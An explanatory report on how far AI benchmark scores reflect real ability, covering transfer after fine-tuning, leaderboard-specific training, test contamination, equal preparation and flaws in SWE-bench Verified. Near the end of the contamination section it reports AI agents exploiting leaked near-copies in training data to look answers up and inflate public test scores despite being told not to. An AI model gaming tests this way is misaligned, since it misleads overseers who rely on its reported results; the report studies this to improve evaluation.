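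Chu and colleagues used Meta's Llama-3.2-Vision, which has 11 billion parameters. They first trained it briefly by imitation so that it followed the answer format. From that same starting point, they then trained it with either more imitation or reinforcement learning. In the comparison of rules, both methods used equal computing power.

| Changed condition | Start (%) | After more imitation (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
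|---|---|---|---|
| Card game in text, new card values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game in images, new card values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation in text, new directions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation in images, new directions | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card game in images, red cards | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation in images, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Every score fell with more imitation training and rose with reinforcement learning. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is too steep to be explained by worse navigation alone. Presumably the model kept answering in compass directions regardless of what the prompt asked for.

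Reinforcement learning had limits too, adding only 3.5 points under the new card values in the text version of the card game. Every run in that version failed without the initial round of imitation, because the model rambled and the grader could not find an answer to reward. When the starting model had already imitated too much, reinforcement learning could not undo the damage. Part of its advantage also came from letting the model revise its answer after a checker responded. The gain under new card values grew from about half a point with one round of checking to 6 points with ten.

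These are toy tasks, and each model was trained on a single rule for a long time. A model trained on thousands of different tasks should be much less likely to rely on one rule.

### From mathematics to coding, planning and conversation

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested whether gains in mathematics carry over to less similar tasks. They first examined more than 20 open-weight models that did well at mathematics and found that many were no better, or were worse, at other tasks. Gains carried over more consistently in models trained with reinforcement learning than in those trained by imitation. Because these models differed in many ways, Huan and colleagues then trained their own.

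In one experiment, researchers trained versions of Qwen3-14B-Base, which had only been pre-trained, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One version learned to imitate solutions with correct final answers from the larger Qwen3-32B. Another was trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded only for correct answers.

| Test | Base (%) | Imitation (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
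| AIME 2024, mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH-500, mathematics | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA, science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench, planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA, medicine | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA, questions in conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval, spotting false statements | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

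The two versions did about equally well at mathematics, so a mathematics leaderboard would have shown little difference between them. They differed greatly on other tests, where imitation lowered the model's instruction-following score by 27 points and reduced its HaluEval score to almost zero.

Mathematics practice probably didn't erase what the model knew about false statements. Huan and colleagues asked their models for a short resignation email and compared the wording with what the base model would have written. The imitation model made 158 unusual word choices, many of them "Wait" or "Hmm", while the reinforcement learning model made 14. The imitation model had learned to deliberate at length over everything, which may have left many of its answers in a form the grader couldn't use.

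Reinforcement learning changes a model less than imitating solutions does, because it strengthens answers the model already produces. On IFEval's instructions, the reinforcement learning model's word predictions had a KL divergence (a standard measure of difference) of 0.019 from the base model's, while the figure was 0.283 for a model that imitated solutions without long reasoning.

To summarise transfer, Huan and colleagues divide the average relative gain on a group of other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics and multiply by 100. The reinforcement learning model's index was 79.6 on other reasoning tests, but most of that comes from ACPBench, where the base model began at 10.7%. Without ACPBench, the published scores give an index of about 15. On tests that need little reasoning, the index was 29.3, and it falls to about 5 without CoQA. A model fresh from pre-training may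 do badly on a test only because it doesn't answer in the expected form, and learning the form would look like transfer.

Reinforcement learning raised scores by an average of 26 percentage points on the four mathematics tests and about 7 on the other tests, excluding ACPBench and CoQA. So even the method that transferred better raised scores nearly four times as much inside the trained area as outside it.

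### Training on a leaderboard's own data

Chatbot Arena, now LM Arena, is the public ranking on which Meta had tested its 27 private variants. Users can ask anything, but the test is easier to prepare for than that suggests because some prompts recur. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word the following month. Some companies also receive far more of the Arena's data than others.

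To estimate how much such data helps, the study fine-tuned three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere, varying only the share of Arena conversations in the training data. In these conversations, people write the prompts and chatbots write the answers. Each version was tested on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, and OpenAI's GPT-4o compared its answers with those of a Llama model of similar size. The study also used a test from outside Arena, the multiple-choice general knowledge test MMLU.

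| Arena share of training data | Wins on ArenaHard (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge fell slightly. No one had tuned the training to get the best result, so a company that tried could probably gain more.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* concludes that the gains are highly specific, but these figures don't fully support that. There is no reason to expect practice at conversation to teach the facts that MMLU tests. A fairer test would have been conversation with people who don't use the Arena, such as a bank's customers, who might also have preferred the trained model. The experiment does show that a model can rise a lot on a popular leaderboard without gaining knowledge.

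An earlier experiment with a similar method had a different result. *Arena Learning* (2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that was trained over several rounds on data from simulated Arena contests, with harder questions each round. Its win rate on another chat test rose from 8.2% to 34.2%, and its average on a group of general benchmarks, including MMLU, rose from 57.75 to 68.08.

### Agents on unfamiliar benchmarks

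Newer experiments train agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps by running commands or using software. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that most of this research tests agents in the environment where they trained. Several studies from 2026 also tested them on other benchmarks.

In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (October 2026), Zou, Ma and colleagues had AI agents build 1,535 tasks for a computer terminal from real professional problems in documentation, code repositories and issue reports. Another agent then tried each task. If the supplied files already did the important work, the builders removed that work so the solver had to do it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted every task twice, and the researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B, a weaker model, to imitate 2,852 of these attempts, which averaged 53 steps each. The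 training set included failed attempts if they showed sensible diagnosis and recovery.

All 12 benchmark scores rose. Those for agent work were:

| Benchmark | Before (%) | After (%) | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, terminal tasks | 46.8 | 60.7 | 1.8 |
| AutomationBench, business software | 5.5 | 17.2 | 3.6 |
| VitaBench, deliveries, shops and travel | 20.5 | 31.8 | 1.8 |
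| τ²-bench, airline customer service | 79.0 | 84.5 | 1.4 |
| τ²-bench, retail customer service | 84.9 | 87.5 | 1.2 |

Measured as odds, the gain on terminal tasks was in the middle of the range, so this training did not clearly widen the gap between terminal tasks and other agent work. The five mathematics and logic scores were already high and rose by 1 to 7 points. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, two larger Qwen models, one with 122 billion parameters, gained about as much as the 27-billion-parameter model.

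Zou and colleagues also looked for contamination. They compared the instructions for every training task with 3,251 test items and found no shared run of 13 words. An OpenAI model then read the 190 most similar pairs in full and judged none to be copies or rewordings. Memorised answers are therefore an unlikely explanation, but the training could still have been aimed at the kinds of task in the tests. The training tasks covered 25 professional fields and included payroll records and hotel bookings, so the model had practised work somewhat like office automation, even though that benchmark was new to it. On VitaBench and τ²-bench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro also played the customer and did some of the judging, which may have favoured a model that had learned from it. AutomationBench, where the gain was largest, checks results against fixed conditions instead.

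The most informative results may come from four research problems, each with a 12-hour limit. The original model always stopped early, once after 12 minutes, when it had scored well on a measure it had invented. The trained model worked for the full 12 hours on all four and scored 8 to 27 points higher (out of 100) on hidden tests. Each model tried each problem only once. But persistence and checking are useful in almost any long task, which would explain why the gains spread so widely.

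*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports a similar result. A model trained on long office tasks, none of them software engineering, improved on five outside benchmarks, including two for software engineering. A companion paper, *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), compares the model's work before and after training. In a code repository, the trained model found and reused an existing checking function. When a student's timetable was overloaded, it kept the course that the instructions required and moved another, while the original model failed to keep track of that requirement as it changed the timetable. These are selected examples, and the first paper says they are consistent with a general mechanism of transfer but do not prove one.

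*Rufus-Air* (2026) is closer to commercial practice because it selects tasks near the model's limit. It removes tasks that the model always or never solves and runs reinforcement learning on the roughly 2,000 that remain. All of these tasks take place in simulated databases with software tools. Scores rose by 7.8 points on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, and by 9.8 on the retail part of τ²-bench. Scores on mathematics, science and programming tests held steady or rose a little.

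Other experiments found less transfer. In preliminary runs for *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), agents improved in the environments where they trained with reinforcement learning and got worse in environments they had not seen. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) tested agents on pairs of terminal tasks, one ordinary and one with something unexpected in the environment. Ordinary training raised scores on both kinds of task but did not narrow the gap between them.

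A gap can also appear when nobody trains the model. *The Trinity* (2026) left its model unchanged and automatically improved the software around it, such as its memory and planning steps. Scores rose by 34 points on the 28 benchmarks that guided the improvements and by 26 points on 18 others.

### Method, variety and distance

The experiments by Chu, Huan and their colleagues suggest that imitation narrows a model and reinforcement learning broadens it. This isn't a general rule, because Zou and colleagues improved every score using only imitation, and reinforcement learning lowered scores in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. Zou and colleagues started from a finished model that already followed instructions, and their examples covered many professions, while Huan and colleagues started from an unfinished model and taught it only mathematics. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026)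 also attributes much of the difference between the two methods to the training data, and proposes filtering the examples so that imitation generalises better.

Variety in the training tasks probably matters at least as much as the training method. The most direct evidence comes from *When Successful Strategies Fail*, which also trained agents on altered versions of its tasks. Unlike ordinary training, this substantially improved their results in unexpected situations they had not seen, with little loss on ordinary tasks. Developers who buy environments from many industries may get the same benefit, but those who buy thousands of tasks modelled on one benchmark probably won't.

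Distance from the test is harder to define, because shared ways of working seem to predict transfer better than shared subject matter does. Practice at office work or software engineering helped with the other, though they have little subject matter in common. Both require an agent to keep track of a goal over many steps and check the result. Mathematics and instruction following seem no further apart than those two, but training on 47,000 mathematics problems added less than a point on IFEval, a test of instruction following.

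### From small open models to the frontier

A stronger model supplied the solutions in *s1*, the imitation half of Huan and colleagues' experiment, and the terminal experiment, so these studies mostly measure how easily a weaker model can catch up. But a company with the best model has no stronger one to copy. It has to rely on people, reinforcement learning, or its own model's reworking of expert solutions, as in Mendes and colleagues' method.

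The gains may also be harder to repeat in frontier models. A model that gives up after 12 minutes can learn persistence from a few thousand examples, and the habit then helps on almost every task. But the leading models of late 2026 already work for hours. If habits like this explain most of the transfer in small models, further training of frontier models will have to teach more specific skills, which may carry over less. However, frontier developers train on a far wider range of tasks than any of these experiments used, which should help transfer.

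One study did include a leading commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a Qwen model. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) had agents write down lessons from failed tasks for later use, without changing the model itself. It found that the agents struggled to generalize partly because they misjudged why they had failed. Because this kind of learning differs from fine-tuning, the results provide little evidence of what GPT-5.6 Sol would gain from new training data.

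Nearly all the outside tests in these experiments were also benchmarks, with tidy instructions and automatic scoring, so the results show whether practice for one benchmark carries over to another. They are only weak evidence of whether it carries over to paid work. Most of the experiments also cover only one round of training, while the constant-gap assumption is about many generations of models. In *s1*, the odds of success rose about twice as much on AIME as on GPQA. If every new generation repeated that, the gap between the two would grow roughly thirtyfold in five generations. In the terminal experiment, the odds rose equally on Terminal-Bench and VitaBench, so the gap between those two would not grow if every generation repeated that result.

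## GSM8K, MMLU and GPQA: leaked questions and test preparation

Researchers running a fine-tuning experiment know what the model trained on, but outsiders usually don't know this about released models. Most developers publish no figures on how much test material their training data contained, and nobody else has the data to check, as Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in a position paper on train-test overlap. Outsiders therefore have to infer from the scores how well a model was prepared for a test. They can write new questions and see whether the model's score falls, or give every model the same preparation and see whether that model's lead over the others disappears.

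### A fresh twin for GSM8K

GSM8K is a set of 8,500 primary-school arithmetic word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. By mid-2024 the best models scored above 95%, but the problems and their answers had been on the web for three years. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) therefore paid people to write a similar set, GSM1k, which they kept private (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*).

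A lower score on a new test modeled on GSM8K shows overfitting only if the new problems are no harder. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, then wrote a new one that took as many, without help from a language model. A second person solved the new problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if the two answers differed. This check and a final audit reduced the set from 2,108 problems to 1,375. Language models make more mistakes with large numbers, so the researchers dropped another 170 problems to make the answers about as large as those in GSM8K.

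They also tested whether the GSM1k problems resembled the GSM8K ones and were about as hard. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems. Only 14 people took the timed test, so it could easily have missed a 10% difference in difficulty, but nothing suggests that the GSM1k problems were harder.

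The models with the largest drops scored 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly every model in Microsoft's Phi family and in the Mistral family did worse on the new problems, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. GPT, Claude and Gemini models dropped little or not at all, and several Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k.

Even the models whose scores fell had learned arithmetic. Phi-2's GSM8K score overstated its ability, since it scored 6 points lower on the new problems. But it still solved more than half of them, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

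Zhang and colleagues considered two reasons why the leading models' scores held up. Their developers may have cleaned the training data more carefully, or the models may have been strong enough to solve new problems even if they had seen the old ones. The researchers lean towards the second, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and a company is unlikely to clean the data for only its largest model.

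Simple arithmetic suggests another reason. Suppose a model can solve a share a of the questions unaided, and leaked answers rescue a share m of those it would otherwise miss. Then

score = a + m × (1 − a)

and the inflation is m × (1 − a). With m at 16%, a model that can solve half of the questions gains 8 points. One that can solve 95% gains 0.8 points, too little to detect with 1,205 questions. The GSM1k result therefore shows that the leading models of 2024 could do school arithmetic, but not that their training data was clean. On a harder test, where the same models would fail half of the questions, the same leak could have added several points.

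### Why leaked questions sometimes make no difference

A model that has memorised a test should assign unusually high probability to the exact wording of its questions. Zhang and colleagues found a moderate rank correlation (0.36) between the probability a model assigned to the GSM8K test questions and how much lower it scored on GSM1k than on GSM8K. But two versions of Mixtral-8x22B had similar drops even though one assigned the questions the lowest probability of all the models and the other the highest. The Llemma models' scores barely dropped, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data.

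Another exception, Math-Shepherd, had one of the largest drops in score, although the questions were relatively hard for it to predict. A second model had graded its reasoning during training, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that these grades passed on information about the correct solutions. Developers can also overfit by collecting data that resembles a benchmark, or by saving several versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best on the benchmark.

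*The Contamination Paradox* argues more generally that how much of a test a model memorises depends on its number of parameters and on how much memorising the test reduces its overall training error. Earlier research had found that leaked questions have almost no effect on models trained on very large amounts of text for their size, as leading models are. Memorising a few copies of a test among trillions of words barely reduces the training error, but memorising copies repeated many times in a small fine-tuning set reduces it much more.

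### Reworded GPQA questions

Developers commonly remove any training text that shares a long run of words with a test question. Rewording can get a question past this filter. For example, "A shop sells 12 boxes of pens a day, with 8 pens in each. How many pens does it sell in 5 days?" could become "Each box holds 8 pens. If 12 boxes leave a shop daily, how many pens is that over 5 days?" Both answers are 480, but the questions share no run of more than three words. A filter that looks for 13 matching words in a row would keep the reworded version, and a model that memorised its answer would have a good chance of recognising the original.

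*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2023 showing that paraphrased test items get past such filters, and later work showing that datasets derived from a benchmark can leak it without matching its text. An openly documented model was found in July 2026 to have trained for ten epochs, or full passes, on lightly reworded questions from GPQA Diamond, the doctoral-level science test.

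GPQA Diamond is especially vulnerable to leaks because it has only 198 questions, each worth about half a percentage point. A model that can solve 60% unaided will miss about 79 of them. If it has memorized the answers to a quarter of those, its score rises to 70%.

Whether ten passes are enough for that depends on the stage of training. At an assumed 300 words per question, ten passes are about 600,000 words. That is less than a millionth of a pre-training set of a trillion words, but 6% of a fine-tuning set of ten million. If *The Contamination Paradox* is right, fine-tuning would push the model far more strongly to memorise the questions.

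Retraining a model without the reworded questions and comparing the scores is the cleanest way to measure how much of its lead came from them. Without a second training run, researchers can compare its lead on GPQA with its lead on other science tests. If it leads its rivals by 6 points on GPQA but by 2 elsewhere, the reworded questions may explain the extra 4 points, though some of those points could reflect real strength in the kind of science GPQA covers.

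### Detecting and removing test questions

Other methods catch some of what exact matching misses, though each has its own blind spot.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Removes training text that shares a run of words with a test item | Misses rewording |
| Similarity search | Removes text whose meaning, represented as numbers, is close to a test item's | A strict limit also removes legitimate lessons on the same topic |
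| Predictability | Checks whether the model finds the test's wording unusually predictable | Weakened if the model trained on reworded questions |
| Canary string | Puts a unique marker in the test files and checks whether the model can reproduce it | Lost when someone copies or rewrites only the questions |
| Changed numbers | Generates new versions of a problem with different values | Covers only small variations of known problems |
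| Fresh twin | Compares scores on old questions and new ones of equal difficulty | Expensive, and hard to match exactly |

Only the first two also clean the data, and both require access to it. The other four can reveal a problem after training but cannot fix it.

Combining methods helps detect contamination. When Zou and colleagues checked the terminal tasks, they added a search for near-duplicates after exact matching and before a model read whole pairs. They compared full task instructions with full test questions, including requirements that a simulated customer would reveal only later in the conversation. They did not include the reference answers in the comparison, so they could have missed a training document that gave away an answer without resembling the question.

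Keeping a test private doesn't protect it completely. To test commercial models on GSM1k, the researchers had to send the questions to the companies' servers. They believed companies don't usually train on data sent this way, but held back a few extra problems in case they were wrong.

AI agents now run many machine-learning experiments themselves, which may make these checks more important. Prasad and colleagues asked seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to build small prediction programs that did well on a public test, and kept a second test with fresh data hidden. In one task, every public test item had near-copies with the same answer in the training data, so a program could look up the answer instead of predicting it. Two AI judges decided that agents had exploited this in 72.5% of cases. Across all three tasks, the figure was 57%, and explicitly telling agents to avoid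 such shortcuts reduced it by only 6 points.

On the one task scored by accuracy, the typical program that the judges counted as cheating scored 25 points lower on the hidden data, while the others lost half a point. The data were artificial tables of numbers, and the agents were told to maximise the public score. The results don't show that agents at AI companies are leaking tests into language models, but they suggest that a company also needs a hidden test if it lets agents choose training data and judges them by a public benchmark.

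### Equal preparation

No filter or private test can detect that a model was trained on the same type of question as the test but not on the test questions themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues looked for this kind of preparation in 56 open-weight models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They split the models into those from before and after November 2023, roughly when developers' technical reports began to describe practices that amount to training for the test. Some developers had added questions with answers to the pre-training data. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 had chosen the mix of pre-training text partly by its effect on benchmark scores.

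Newer models often have more computing power behind them, so the researchers first had to allow for that. They estimated each model's pre-training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word, and fitted the formula

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the score from guessing, C is compute, and c is the point at which models start to beat guessing. α is the gain from further compute. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models at equal compute. This lead was more than 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

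The researchers fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 worked mathematics problems for GSM8K. Each model went through each dataset three times. When the researchers retested the models and refitted the formula, θ was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero on both benchmarks. The older models, some of which had scored no better than guessing, improved a great deal, and the newer ones improved much less.

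This preparation took little compute, but it was enough to create or remove a 19-point lead. The mathematics set contained 200 million tokens, so training a 7-billion-parameter model on it for three passes takes about 2.5 × 10^19 operations. That is 0.25% of the roughly 10^22 operations used to pre-train Pythia 6.9B, one of the older models.

The equal scores alone don't prove that preparation caused the original lead, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to recreate it. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the same data and compared them with the originals. The copies led by slightly more than the newer models had. When the researchers then fine-tuned both groups further, the lead disappeared again.

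The researchers also changed the form of the questions. ARC and HellaSwag, which test school science and common sense, are usually scored by which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. In that form, newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers listed the options as A, B, C and D, as MMLU does, the newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. Removing the lettered options from MMLU eliminated their lead there. This suggests that the newer models were better at multiple choice, but not necessarily more knowledgeable. Memorised questions can't easily explain the results, because the content was the same in both forms.

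The adjustment also changed the models' rankings. On GSM8K, the 56 models moved by an average of 7.7 places, and one moved by 21. Before the adjustment, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 family clearly beat Meta's Llama 2 at equal compute, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families followed nearly the same curve of score against compute.

### Sudden jumps in ability

Researchers had noticed that small models do no better than guessing on MMLU, while scores rise quickly once models pass a certain size. These jumps, known as emergence, worry forecasters because they cannot be predicted from small models' results.

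Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that older models' scores began to rise at about 10^22 operations of pre-training, the scale of Pythia 6.9B. After the models trained on 64,000 practice questions, that starting point fell to about 6 × 10^20 operations, the scale of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. A straight line against the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation in scores before the practice and 95% after it.

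The smaller models presumably had some of the knowledge but couldn't show it in the required form. For example, they tend to pick option A whatever the question. The jump on MMLU remained when the researchers used a score that gives credit for partial confidence, although emergence had earlier been explained by scoring that counts only right and wrong answers.

Giving every model the same practice helps forecasting, because small models' scores then predict larger models' scores much better. A forecaster working from unprepared models might see years of scores no better than guessing, then a sudden rise, and mistake a change in preparation for a breakthrough.

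### Rankings that agree

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt later tested whether equal preparation also makes benchmarks agree on model rankings. They fine-tuned 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters separately for each of 24 benchmarks, 1,464 times in all. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

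The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average ranked 24% of model pairs in opposite orders before the training and 12% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. After the training, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, which suggests that much of the models' apparent specialisation came from differences in what they had been trained on.

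Moritz Hardt, a co-author of both studies, has since written a book on the subject, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025). Its case against benchmarks includes overfitting, gaming and poor transfer to the real world. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and considers them broken but fixable. Part of the case for them comes from ImageNet, the image-recognition test behind the deep-learning boom of the 2010s. Its scores were fragile, but its ranking of models carried over well to other tests. Everyone in that period trained on the same data, whereas language models train on whatever their developers collect. An essay with the same title as the book asks whether you would prefer the worse student who prepared or the better one who didn't.

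LM-Harmony, a public leaderboard, now ranks models after equal fine-tuning. *Leaderboard Incentives* gives a theoretical argument for doing so. It treats benchmarking as a game between developers and proves that ordinary benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer can gain by changing strategy alone. Some developer therefore always has a reason to adjust its training to the test again. If the organiser fine-tunes every model before testing, then under mild conditions there is exactly one equilibrium, in which the benchmark ranks the models by their underlying quality.

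The practical obstacle is that an organiser needs suitable training data and the ability to train every model, which rules out most comparisons of leading commercial systems. The choice of training data can also greatly affect scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small model on a thousand examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its score on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

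### Preparation without a training set

Wang and Heckel replace the training set with the benchmark's own questions. They first train the model by reinforcement learning on one question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. The model then attempts each remaining question many times. Training treats the most common answer to each question as correct and rewards attempts that match it, so this stage needs no answer key.

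This works when a model's most common answer is right but the model doesn't give it reliably. If 40% of its attempts agree on the right answer and the rest are spread across different wrong ones, training can push the 40% towards 100%. If the most common answer is wrong, training makes the model more consistently wrong. A rise in the score is therefore good evidence that the model already had much of the ability before training.

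They applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba and to versions that other groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the published results, the fine-tuned versions beat the original by an average of 27 points. After all the models had the same practice, the average lead almost vanished, and the original beat several of the fine-tuned versions. Part of the 27-point lead may come from differences in testing, since the published scores came from separate papers.

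The one version that kept its lead was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained to imitate a much stronger model. Wang and Heckel conclude that this kind of training can add reasoning ability that practice alone doesn't. This matters for the trade in expert data, because worked solutions from people who know more than the model could have the same effect.

The method trains models on the test questions, so Wang and Heckel checked whether it creates the problem it is meant to correct. They let models practise on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half. Scores on the two halves were nearly identical, so the models had learned how to handle such questions, not just settled on answers to particular ones.

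Equal preparation can raise low scores too. On a test of clinical diagnosis from patient histories, examinations and laboratory results, models that did poorly at first reached an accuracy comparable to doctors' after practice. An unfamiliar benchmark can therefore understate what a model could do. If a model has practised the work but not the test format, g, the ratio of benchmark to real ability, might be below 1.

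### When preparation is useful learning

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training for the test to altitude training. The 1968 Olympics took place in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude did better. The organisers of later Games didn't ban altitude training, and athletes came to see it as a good way to train in general.

One objection to this method is that fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics problems may make a model better at mathematics by any standard. If the newer models had already had such training, their 19-point lead on GSM8K was real, even if the older models could easily catch up with the same training. People who pay to use a model can seldom retrain it, so they depend on what it can do now. Zhang and colleagues accept this, and recommend testing models as they are if people will use them that way, and giving models equal preparation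 before testing when the aim is to judge their potential.

The objection is much stronger for GSM8K than for MMLU, because working through a calculation step by step is useful in many jobs, while picking the right letter from four is useful in almost none. The lead on MMLU also disappeared when the letters were removed, without any extra training, so it can't have reflected much additional knowledge. There was no comparable check for GSM8K. Its 19 points may partly reflect skill that carries over to other calculations and partly familiarity with a style of problem.

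Other kinds of preparation fall in between. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way to choose pre-training text by its similarity to benchmark questions. The developer trains a small, fast classifier to recognise the 10% of a sample most similar to the questions, then keeps the 10% of the full text that the classifier scores highest. The model trains on ordinary documents, which may well teach it something useful, but the choice of benchmark determines which subjects they cover, and subjects without a benchmark make up less of the training text.

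### What growing preparation does to a trend line

Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* distinguishes between ranking models correctly and measuring their level of ability correctly. If every developer prepares equally hard for a benchmark, the ranking is sound even though all the scores are too high. The ranking is enough for choosing a model, but forecasting when models will reach a given ability also requires an accurate measure of their level, or at least a constant gap between scores and real ability.

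The newer models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied had more test preparation than the older ones, which accounted for part of the rise in scores over time. After the adjustment for preparation, the improvement in the best results at a given amount of compute since November 2023 was only a sixth as large. Forecasts should shrink by less than that, because scores also rise when developers use more compute, and the adjustment doesn't remove those gains.

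The gains from preparing for a single benchmark are also limited. The newer models improved little with extra practice, which suggests that by 2024 practice had already produced most of the improvement it could on MMLU and GSM8K. In the invented example below, improvements in real ability add 5 points a year, and full preparation adds a total of 20 points over two years.

| Year | Score without preparation (%) | Added by preparation (points) | Published score (%) |
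|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| 2 | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| 3 | 55 | 20 | 75 |
| 4 | 60 | 20 | 80 |

A forecaster who extends the trend from the first two years expects 100% in year 4, when the published score will be 80% and the score without test preparation 60%. From year 2, the gap is constant in percentage points, so the two scores rise at the same rate. But benchmarks saturate quickly, so a forecaster who moves to each new one as it appears would mostly see the early, steep stretch. A trend joined from several benchmarks could therefore stay too steep indefinitely.

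None of this evidence covers the leading models of late 2026. Outsiders can rarely give those models the same training before a test, but their developers could. If a company did this with each new generation and published the scores from before and after, a shrinking benefit from the training would show how much of the rise in ordinary scores came from better preparation.

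## SWE-bench Verified: passing tests and acceptable code

A right answer on GSM8K is right by any standard, so leaks and test preparation are the main reasons to distrust a high score. Programming benchmarks have the further problem that their automatic tests check only part of what a programmer's colleagues expect. SWE-bench Verified, the usual measure of coding ability from 2024 to early 2026, had both problems, and researchers have studied it closely enough to estimate how the gap between scores and real ability changed from one model to the next.

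### How the benchmark works

Each task in SWE-bench, released in 2023, starts from an issue, which is a bug report or request posted to one of 12 open-source Python projects. A programmer has since resolved the issue with a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers reviewed and merged into the main code. The model gets the issue and the code from before that change, and has to write its own patch. The patch must pass all of a set of tests that the model isn't given. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while others check that features that already worked still do.

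Many of the original tasks were unfair. One was based on a report that a setting in the scikit-learn library had no effect. The hidden test required a warning with the exact wording that the programmers had agreed on in a later discussion, which the model couldn't see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers checked 1,699 tasks. Three people reviewed each task, and a serious objection from any one was enough to remove it. This eliminated 68.3%, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest.

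GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, compared with 16% of the original SWE-bench. By February 2026 the best score on Verified was 80.9%. Better models account for only part of that rise, because scores also depend on the software that lets a model search and edit code. On an easier subset of the original benchmark, GPT-4's score ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on that software.

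Progress had slowed by then, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting the score and advised other developers to stop too. It gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

### The audit and the leaks

OpenAI audited the 138 of the 500 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, but the true share could be higher because nobody audited the other 362 problems. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

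In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests accepted only a particular implementation. One task was to change a diagram-drawing tool, and its tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned. A working solution with a different function name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features that were not in the task description. One mathematics task described a single bug, but its tests came from a pull request that fixed three.

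OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the solutions. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, with up to 15 turns to draw out details. GPT-5 had the solutions, so OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too much. Given a fragment of one task description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the human programmer's fix. Claude quoted a comment from the code word for word, and Gemini recited the details of a task and its fix when given only the task's ID.

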